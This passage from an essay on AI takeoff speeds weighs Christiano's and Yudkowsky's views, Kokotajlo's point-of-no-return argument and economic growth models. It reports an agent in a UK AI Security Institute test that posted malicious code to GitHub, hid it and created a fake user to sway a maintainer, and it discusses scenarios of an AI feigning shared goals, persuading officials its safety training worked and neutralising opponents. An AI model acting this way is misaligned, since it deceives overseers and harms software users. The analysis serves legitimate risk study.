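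Christiano had three replies:

- AlphaGo shows what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where the best work had come from individual programmers. An industry that has already put in trillions has no such step left to take. He put AI research at about $10 billion a year in 2021, far below the trillions he expected. He also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.
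- Methods that help with general problem solving should also help with the other things people do with machine learning, so the important path is unlikely to be one that nobody finds profitable.
- If a system that ends the world can come out of nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should come out of nowhere too, and they don't.

Yudkowsky could reject the last reply because he expected regulation to keep such products off the market. He accepted that dozens of competitors might already be chasing profits along the path, though he did not think this was usual for major inventions. He also noted that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had an advantage over rivals that were investing billions. A neglected prototype becomes less likely as companies spend more money on more approaches, but high total spending alone doesn't rule one out.

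### Why they could not agree on a bet

Yudkowsky expects fairly steady progress until a sudden end, so his forecasts differ most from Christiano's at the point when nobody would be left to pay a bet. Christiano still asked him for predictions about the period before then, because he objected to Yudkowsky's claim that events kept surprising gradualists.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did not agree to the proposed bet on income from Codex. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He might have bet that progress would not follow one specific path. Christiano did not want that bet because he expected to be more surprised than Yudkowsky by big jumps in value, but not by disappointments.

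In the comments, Christiano made a more precise forecast about machine translation. He guessed it was worth about $100 million a year, and expected most of its future growth, in proportional terms, to come in years when its value less than tripled. If its value doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in between six and seven years. A single year of fiftyfold growth would be strong evidence against his forecast. Yudkowsky thought large jumps in use were possible, but was much less sure that any company could charge high prices. Christiano preferred not to count users because the result depends too much on who counts as a user, and the two could not agree on a measure they both cared about.

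Measures of ability raised the same problem. Alexander reports an argument over a standard test of how well language models predict text. The commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on the test. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that nothing obvious about the scores explains why a model that scores 0.80 is useful and one that scores 0.90 is largely useless. Yudkowsky agreed and said that someone can always find a smooth trend afterwards. Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred.

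In their eventual bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky thought an AI win before 2025 slightly more likely than Christiano did. A bet like this provides little evidence about whose view is right. If one view implied a 20% chance of a win and the other 10%, a win would double the odds in favour of the first view, and a failure would cut them by about 11%. Either result would also bear only indirectly on the question of world output, and Alexander advised readers to move only "a little" towards Yudkowsky if AI won.

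### What has happened since

AI that is not yet decisive is already widely used, as premise 2 and a weak form of premise 3 would suggest. This is only slight evidence against Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that he would be only mildly surprised if AI was "a pretty big deal" ten years later without being truly general. The things he thought people might see by then included self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions.

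How strongly commercial success counts against the sudden view depends on what that view predicts about revenue. Suppose someone who holds it thinks general AI's yearly revenue just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with an equal chance for each of the six tenfold steps in between. Suppose too that on the gradual view, revenue will pass through all six. If revenue reaches $10 billion without a takeoff, three of the steps are ruled out and the odds of the gradual view double. At $1 trillion, they are six times what they were at the start. The sudden view has to set some limit on the economic effects of today's kind of AI, because if that AI transforms the economy first, the takeoff is slow by definition. Its defenders therefore can't say that it concerns only a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and predicts nothing about today's products.

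Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view changed partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. A count of theorems would show a jump, but this does not mean that the underlying progress was sudden. If many open problems are about equally hard, a system that improves a little every month will solve almost none of them for a long time and then a great many at once. Steady progress in ability can therefore produce a sudden change in results, which supports Yudkowsky's warning about smooth lines.

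According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano described an agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It then tried to hide what it had done, and created a false user to persuade the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could hide most but not all of its actions to hold back. This agent acted and was caught, so at least some dangerous behaviour has appeared in a weaker form first. We can't tell from this incident whether other systems are holding back successfully.

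### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and people are as unable to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin reports that on a podcast a few days later, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

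A four-year doubling that finished within the three-year horizon, by November 2029, would have had to start by November 2025, before Christiano spoke. The table shows the growth needed after November 2026, assuming that world output grew by 3% a year until then.

| Takeover after | Start of the four-year period | Growth needed each year from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | November 2025 | 25% |
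| 2 years | November 2024 | 37% |
| 1 year | November 2023 | 83% |

This is arithmetic from the dates, not Christiano's forecast. A takeover within three years would also not settle the four-year test, which only requires a four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling. Output could keep rising under AI control and complete a four-year doubling later. The coin-flip estimate also implies about an even chance of no takeover in the period.

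A short horizon does not contradict premises 1 to 4 either. Progress can pass through every intermediate stage and still be too quick for the economy to double on the way. Davidson's three-year takeoff is gradual in this sense, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* adds that he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano about a world whose "final descent" began in 2025, less than four years before its end, with too little time for output to double. Christiano answered that some important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed in that case, and that he wouldn't put much stock in it.

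## Could AI change the world before growth rises?

AI that people would pay a lot for still has to enter ordinary production before it can raise GDP, and that may take years. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the world could pass the point of no return in the meantime.

He treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of AI, each of which comes after a lag once AI has the necessary abilities. For example, suppose AI that could greatly raise world growth appears in year 0 but takes five years to spread, while AI that could take control of events appears in year 3 and needs one year to do it. The point of no return then comes in year 4 and growth rises in year 5, even though the economically useful AI had a three-year head start. If the useful AI spreads in two years instead, growth rises in year 2, before the point of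 no return. Growth rises first whenever the head start is longer than the difference between the two lags.

Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time must show that the abilities are closely related and the lags similar. Even then, he doesn't think GDP would be a useful guide, because if all the important abilities arrive at once, he expects a sudden takeoff, with growth speeding up shortly after the point of no return.

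This shows that either event could come first, but not which is more likely to. Christiano's view requires only that growth speeds up first, however long the gap, and not knowing how long the lags are is no reason to think either order more likely. Kokotajlo later made the stronger claim that the point of no return would probably come first. That claim depends on specific ways AI could be slow to affect GDP or quick to affect everything else.

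### Industries closed to new methods

Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep useful AI from showing up in growth figures until shortly before the world ends. He argued that self-driving cars, like new vaccines, would be stuck waiting for approval unless the AI could also manipulate officials. He advised developers against building such an AI, because he considers manipulating people the most dangerous skill to give a system they hope to control. On this view, the first AI able to get around regulation would also be able to end the world, which would leave no time for growth to rise.

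Growth could also stay flat without any catastrophe. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, written in 2023, looked at four large American industries and argued that politics and slow institutions were holding them back, and that better software would not help much:

- **Housing:** Local land-use rules are the biggest cause of high housing costs in large cities. The internet had not even reduced the commission of nearly 6% that estate agents took on most sales.
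- **Energy:** Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline or power line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- **Transport:** The federal government opposed removing even one worker from the crews of cargo trains, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years.
- **Health:** The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry.

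Dourado did expect AI to disrupt the media, where nobody needs a permit. But he estimated that the media made up perhaps 2% of world GDP, and he doubted that a million times more content would change his life.

How much this matters for growth depends on how much of the economy is open to AI. Suppose the closed industries grow by 2% a year. For the whole economy to grow by 10%, the open industries must grow at these rates:

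| Share of spending in open industries | Growth they need in that year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 402% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 40% | 22% |
| 70% | 13% |

An AI boom confined to the media could not plausibly produce 10% growth. If 40% of the economy is open, however, AI could push growth to Christiano's marker without changes to land-use rules or drug trials. That pace would be harder to sustain if people spent a smaller share of their money on the open industries as those industries' products became cheaper. Dourado's four industries are large, but he says little about manufacturing and dismisses construction robots quickly.

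In the LessWrong forum discussion *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a commenter accepts stagnation in all of Dourado's big sectors and looks at computer chips instead. The commenter estimates that chipmaking alone could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, or by about 2030 if it grew by 100% a year. It takes this long because the industry starts small. If chips made up 0.5% of world output, 30% growth would add only 0.15 percentage points to world growth in the first year. The extra chips would also need buyers and electricity. The commenter is more hopeful than Dourado about energy because solar panels and batteries keep improving.

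Rules also become harder to keep as the gains from changing them grow. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one refuses to use AI and grows by 3% a year. If the other grows by 4%, it is about 4% larger after four years, and few voters would notice. If it grows by 20%, it is 84% larger, and the government that refused AI would have to worry about falling behind militarily as well as in living standards. But this pressure only starts once a large country has changed its rules, and the others then need time to react. The pressure is therefore a good reason to doubt that rules could hold back growth for decades, but it gives less reason to expect growth to rise before the point of no return.

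Christiano answered Kokotajlo more directly. He expects AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could use them to speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better AI existed. This is most plausible for software, which a company can deliver to millions of customers overnight, and less plausible for drugs or chip plants. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind.

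### AI that its owners don't sell

A developer may prefer to use its best AI for its own research. Kokotajlo imagines research tools improving so quickly that, by the time the early ones have raised world growth above 3%, at least one of their successors can soon cause a point of no return. GDP would include some of this work, because statisticians count a company's own research as investment. But they value it largely by its cost, so if AI did a thousand times as much research for the same money, its recorded value would barely change.

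States could also keep AI to themselves. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, rival superpowers enter a kind of cold war and most of the world's best AI research is not for sale. The technology could speed up world growth, but only a few governments are allowed to use it.

AI companies already have considerably more capable models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep their most advanced future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers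 share AI models. These models affected the world outside the companies without anyone buying them, and neither event would noticeably change GDP.

Outsiders may still benefit from a model that a company keeps internal. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep the most advanced AI to themselves but give outsiders some access through products for business, science and mathematics. Companies also need sales to pay for chips, and a firm that withholds a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

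### How long the release gaps last

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but gave access only to a handful of partners. Anthropic said the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. By June, about two months later, the public had access to a new frontier model, Fable 5.

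The US government then began to restrict releases as well. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to new models up to 30 days before their release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Later that month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The company restored access about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

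It is unclear how much control the government now has. A source told CNBC that companies would need explicit government approval for each partner (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), but a White House official told CNBC that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

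Restrictions like these delay economic effects less than they delay public access, because the early partners have often included large companies that can put a model to work. The restrictions also came under pressure from abroad within weeks. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." Such pressure should eventually weaken restrictive rules.

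In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. That pause has no fixed end. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

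Those short leads limit how long one company can delay AI's economic effects. If it withholds a model and a rival releases an equally good one four months later, buyers wait only four months. A longer delay would require companies or governments to act together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws to slow frontier development, though he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

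Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research would continue. Amodei also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to add about 3.5 to 5 months to the time until AI can do nearly all white-collar work. These estimates are very uncertain and are about AI's abilities rather than economic output, but the economic effects would presumably be delayed by similar amounts. These delays are short compared with the years a technology can take to spread through the economy.

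A lag of a few months between the best AI models and the ones the public uses matters more when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the lag is always six months. If AI's potential contribution to output doubles every year, the public models can contribute about 71% as much as the best ones. If it doubles every two months, they can contribute only an eighth as much. Growth would still speed up after a six-month delay, but in a fast takeoff the point of no return could come during that delay.

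### Too expensive for ordinary work

A company might sell its best AI openly and still have few buyers. Kokotajlo imagines a very intelligent AI that costs $1 million a day to run. It could not profitably replace office workers, but a political faction that wanted to run a country might pay $365 million a year for its advice. In another example, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. If a skilled worker costs $50 an hour, the AI's price must fall 200-fold before it can compete. That would take almost eight years if the price halves every year, or a little over two years if it falls tenfold every year.

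The owner of such a system could still use it on problems whose answers are valuable to many people. At $10,000 an hour, running it for a week would cost about $1.7 million, which is cheap if the result is a much better battery. Someone would then have to test the battery and build factories before GDP rose much. High running costs keep AI out of ordinary jobs, but it could still raise growth later through inventions.

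### Faster routes to a point of no return

Kokotajlo argues that war and politics can move faster than the world economy. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, while a surge in world growth might have to wait for new factories and for new firms to displace established ones. An AI could cause a point of no return without conquering anyone, just by neutralising the people who might stop it, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". The AI could persuade powerful people that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as many respected people would probably already be saying.

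The opposition is much larger now. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). CyberScoop describes a broad voter backlash against AI in that month's midterm elections. An AI would have more people to win over than Kokotajlo assumed, although a more capable AI might be more persuasive.

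People could cause a similar result with weaker AI. Kokotajlo imagines a company or government project that dismisses the risks and uses its latest tools to win the argument over them. He also worries that widespread AI persuasion could damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer solve the safety problem.

A catastrophe could be quicker still. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth. He did not list them, and the number depends on what counts as existential, but destruction takes less cooperation than growth. World output is about $100 trillion, so raising growth from 3% to 6% requires firms in many countries to produce an extra $3 trillion in one year, whereas a single group could release a dangerous virus. GDP would fall only after the release, so GDP data would not provide a warning.

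### Two scenarios

Kokotajlo uses two scenarios to show that his definition of slow takeoff and Christiano's can give opposite answers.

In the first, new technologies take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems are very profitable, there have been many warning shots, many projects are competing, and the public is alarmed, so the takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's five conditions. Then someone builds a powerful AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and it neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have spread. AI research speeds up dramatically soon afterwards. World growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year with no period of 30% growth in between, so the takeoff was fast by the four-year test.

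AI could be very profitable while growth stayed at 3%. An AI industry that grew from nothing to $500 billion a year over five years would equal only 0.5% of world output, adding about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Its benefits to users could be larger, but they would also take time to spread.

In the second scenario, a government works with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. Together they build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opponents. Its cost, a shortage of computing power and the restrictions on its use then slow its economic effect. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test. But that four-year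 doubling would come too late to serve as an early warning.

Both scenarios depend on the AI neutralising its opponents faster than companies can change the economy. If it needed ten years to win over or outmanoeuvre governments, useful AI would have time to raise growth first.

### European conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and controlled or pushed around many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. He thinks a point of no return had passed by then, because it was fairly clear that Western powers would dominate the world. Nobody could have known that in the year 1000. Yet world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually said to have begun in 1760, and by Kokotajlo's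 dating, world growth didn't really increase until around 1850.

Christiano once compared slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take 1.5 to 15 years. During that time, the world would be past the point of no return, but growth would look ordinary.

The claim about growth mostly holds up. Davidson's doubling times of 539 years in 1500 and 223 years in 1820 imply that world growth rose from about 0.13% to 0.31% a year. Growth had more than doubled before 1850, but the increase was less than 0.2 percentage points over three centuries, too slow for anyone living at the time to have noticed.

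The date of the point of no return is much less certain. In 1700 the Qing and Mughal empires still ruled most of China and India, which had a large share of the world's people and output. Britain began to conquer India in earnest only after 1757, and its first war with China started in 1839, when Britain already had steamships. For much of Asia, European domination came at about the same time as industrialisation and partly because of it. In the Americas it came much earlier, but Cortés had thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of his opponents, advantages that an AI takeover might not have.

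Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. He suggests that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine, in which case the conquest stage may already have begun. He also takes seriously an objection Christiano raised to the precedent.

The conquests had large economic effects long before world growth rose. Kokotajlo recommends the book *1493* for its account of how quickly colonialism reshaped the world economy. By 1700, American silver was reaching China, and enslaved Africans were growing sugar in the Caribbean for European buyers. A merchant could have seen the change in cargoes and prices, but total world output was still close to its old trend.

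## How much warning would growth figures give?

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. With a few added assumptions, we can use this division to estimate the warning time, from the first visible rise in growth to the year in which output doubles.

### AI as a perfect substitute

Suppose people's output stays fixed at 1, while AI's output is now A and is multiplied by g every year. If AI is a perfect substitute for human work, total output is 1 + A now and 1 + gA a year later. Total output doubles in that year if 1 + gA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1/(g − 2). This requires g to be above 2. If AI's output only doubles each year, total output can never double in a single year because people's output stays fixed.

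If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 as much as people, so total output has risen from about 1.01 to 2 times human output, just short of the doubling that the four-year test requires. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the doubling year starts when AI produces only 1/8 as much as people, and total output has risen by just 12.5% in the previous four years.

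Output four years before the doubling year is 1 + A/g⁴, and the takeoff is slow if output at least doubles from that level by the start of the doubling year. Substituting A = 1/(g − 2) reduces this condition to g ≤ 3 − 2/g⁴, which holds if g is below about 2.97. If people's output also grows by 3% a year, the boundary rises to about 3.2.

The table shows how much total output grows in each year before the doubling year.

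| Year | AI output triples each year | AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| Four years before | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Three years before | 7% | 0.1% |
| Two years before | 20% | 1.1% |
| One year before | 50% | 11% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an observer watches for the first twelve months in which AI adds one percentage point to growth. Those months begin when A is 0.01/(g − 1.01). The doubling year starts about 4.8 years after they begin if AI's output triples annually, and 2.1 years after if it grows tenfold. The observer can't measure the twelve months until they are over, so the warning is 3.8 years in the first case and about one year in the second.

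An extra percentage point would also be easy to miss, because world growth normally varies between about 3 and 5%. An observer who waits for a clearly abnormal year, in which AI adds 7 points or more, has two years left if AI's output triples each year. If output grows tenfold each year, the first abnormal year ends just as the doubling year begins.

The first commenter under the post also put the boundary at roughly a tripling each year. He or she thought AI's economic output was already growing faster than that, but expected the pace to fall. Part of the growth came from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to increase once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. AI research also needs chips and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers would not double its results. The commenter had once given a fast takeoff, as defined by the four-year test, a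 30% chance and now gave it 40 to 50%, with almost all of that probability on paths close to the boundary.

According to the same reply, the warning could be shorter because most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. AI progress could then accelerate when AI's total output equals that of millions of people, long before it equals that of billions. In the model, g would rise while A was still tiny. If A triples each year until it reaches 0.01 and then grows tenfold each year, the 4.8 years shrink to about 2.

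### Bottlenecks and cost disease

Today AI mostly works alongside people and can rarely replace a whole worker. The tasks in a job are often complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more useful. The reply's writer expected this to slow the takeoff considerably, because AI that is useless on its own can still raise output by helping people. Another participant thought AI would depend too little on people for this effect to matter, but agreed that a slow takeoff would otherwise be likely.

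In a hypothetical clinic, each visit requires an hour of analysis and an hour of hands-on treatment. The staff can do both and work 2,000 hours a month. AI then speeds up the analysis.

| Speed of analysis | Hours per visit | Visits per month | Analysis as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1,333 | 33% |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 1,818 | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 1.001 | 1,998 | 0.1% |

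Making analysis ten times faster raises output by 82%, but making it another hundred times faster adds only 10%, because treatment has become the bottleneck. The clinic can never double its visits by improving analysis alone. If the speed of analysis doubles every year, output grows by 33% in the first year, then 20%, 11% and 6%. Growth slows in this example, whereas it speeds up in the two-part model, even though AI improves at a steady rate in both. A first year of faster growth could therefore be the start of either path.

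The last column of the table illustrates the economist William Baumol's idea of cost disease. As spending shifts away from whatever becomes cheap, overall growth approaches the rate of the activities that improve slowly. If nurses get 1% better at treatment each year, the clinic's growth will eventually settle at about 1%, however fast the software improves.

The example also assumes that the staff who did the analysis can switch to treating patients. If half the staff can only analyse and the other half can only treat, automating the analysis produces no extra visits.

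For a small improvement, the gain in output is roughly the task's share of total cost multiplied by the proportion of its cost saved. When analysis is half of the clinic's costs, a 10% saving on analysis adds about 5% to output. After the tenfold speedup, another 10% saving adds less than 1%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this rule to the whole United States in 2024. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists Acemoglu's inputs. He took 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving on labour was 27%. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, and allowing for non-labour costs brings the gain in total factor productivity to 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

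That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since its inputs describe the AI of 2023 and early 2024. It was also sensitive to those inputs from the start. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times as much. If AI saved half the labour cost of 40% of tasks, the formula would give a large but still gradual gain of about 11% over ten years, or roughly one point a year.

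### The case that growth never takes off

One view is that AI will keep improving but its effects will stay gradual and will not transform the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the argument of Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", his term for bottlenecks.

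The historical record is good evidence that a single transformative technology need not raise the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly everything, because earlier inventions all left a large share of the work to people.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited quantities for free. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers use more of a task that has become cheaper in place of others. At σ = 0 they need tasks in fixed proportions, as in the clinic. At σ = 1 each task keeps its share of spending whatever its price. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If the free tasks used to make up a share s of costs, output multiplies by

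(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI took over all cognitive labour, estimated at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19%. With a higher elasticity of substitution (σ = 0.75), the same change would more than triple output.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which amounts to assuming that displaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and the gain from free cognitive labour would be about 78%. Spread over 20 years, that would add almost 3 percentage points to annual growth, compared with 0.9 points for the 19% gain. The true gain is probably between 19% and 78%, since only some office workers could retrain as electricians or carers.

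Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which workers do move between tasks and automation speeds up the search for new ideas. In one version, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

This version of the model has three different endings. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The third lies in between, with the share of tasks that need people shrinking towards zero but never reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so even perfect growth figures over that period would not show whether an explosion was coming.

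The faster version assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, well above what the United States has recorded, so it can't be taken as a timetable, and a later start would shift all the dates.

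The slow version also has a weak point, because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of what fraction of tasks firms had automated in each period. Jones and Tonetti, who asked ChatGPT for the estimates, call this a "heroic measurement". They infer from them that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across American business. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

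*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. People who agree about σ can still disagree about growth over the next 15 years if they expect bottlenecks to last for different lengths of time.

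### When machines can build machines

The clinic has a fixed number of staff. An economy can't quickly make more workers either, but it can make more machines, which matters a great deal if the machines can do the workers' jobs. Trammell and Korinek (2023) work through the consequences in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in 2025.

Suppose machines can do everything people do, an economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out every year. If the machines produce 40% of their own value each year, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year (a quarter of 40%, minus 5%). If they produce 100% of their value, the stock grows by 20%. Total output grows at nearly the same rate once machines do most of the work. This growth requires no further inventions, but if engineers keep making the machines more productive, the growth rate keeps rising.

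Land and raw materials would slow this, but perhaps not by much. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. In a model where that share stays at 5% and the rest goes to machines, technological progress of 1% a year produces long-run growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share is a third. But if resources became a true bottleneck, their share of income would rise and growth would eventually stop.

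Trammell and Korinek also describe how an economy could reach this stage without any breakthrough. If the technology already existed to build a robot that could replace one worker, but each robot cost $1 million, nobody would build one while workers were cheaper. In their model, with capital receiving a third of income, robots start to pay for themselves once the economy has $500,000 of other capital per worker. An economy that has $250,000 now would take 35 years to reach that level if the figure grew by 2% a year. If the price of a robot halved tomorrow, robots would pay for themselves immediately.

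Growth figures look ordinary until that point, because robots have no effect before anyone buys them. Growth then rises gradually as the robots accumulate. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come eventually, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". The price of robots relative to wages would have been a much better warning than GDP.

### From 20% to 100% of tasks

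Davidson's takeoff model starts from what AI can do and estimates how quickly that could change. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. The time between the two then depends on how fast effective compute grows:

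| Growth in effective compute each year | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 5.7 years |
| 20 times | 3.1 years |
| 100 times | 2 years |

Two feedback loops speed up AI progress as AI improves. In the first, impressive systems attract investment, which pays for more chips and larger training runs. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that Davidson's model includes a "wakeup time" when investors notice AI's potential, and that this had not yet happened when he published the model in January 2023. In the second, AI helps with AI research. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of at least 1.3 and possibly 1.8. In his simulations, automating AI research shortened the time from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

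The most uncertain part is the size of the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson got a small gap by comparing chimpanzees with humans, whose brains are only about three times as large. But AI has unusual strengths, such as a huge memory and constant attention, which could let it do the first 20% long before the rest. Machines have already taken over most of the work that people did in 1700 without coming close to general intelligence.

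This interval measures AI's capability, not its realised impact. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. If the AI was safe, he thought its actual use would take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because of slow adoption, opposition from workers and caution about handing over decisions. AI would then be able to do every cognitive task while the economy was still in the early years of using it. He expected the reverse if AI turned against people, because its impact could then jump without anyone having to adopt it.

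He also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. That leaves about an 85% chance that it would be adding at least that much, but even this might not show up in growth figures. If AI took five years to add $3 trillion, or about 3% of world output, it would raise world growth by only 0.6 percentage points a year, which nobody could reliably detect.

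### Feedback that outruns diminishing returns

Newer work examines whether automated research would make growth explosive, meaning that each doubling of output takes less time than the last. New ideas tend to become harder to find, which slows growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) identifies two feedback loops that speed it up: progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

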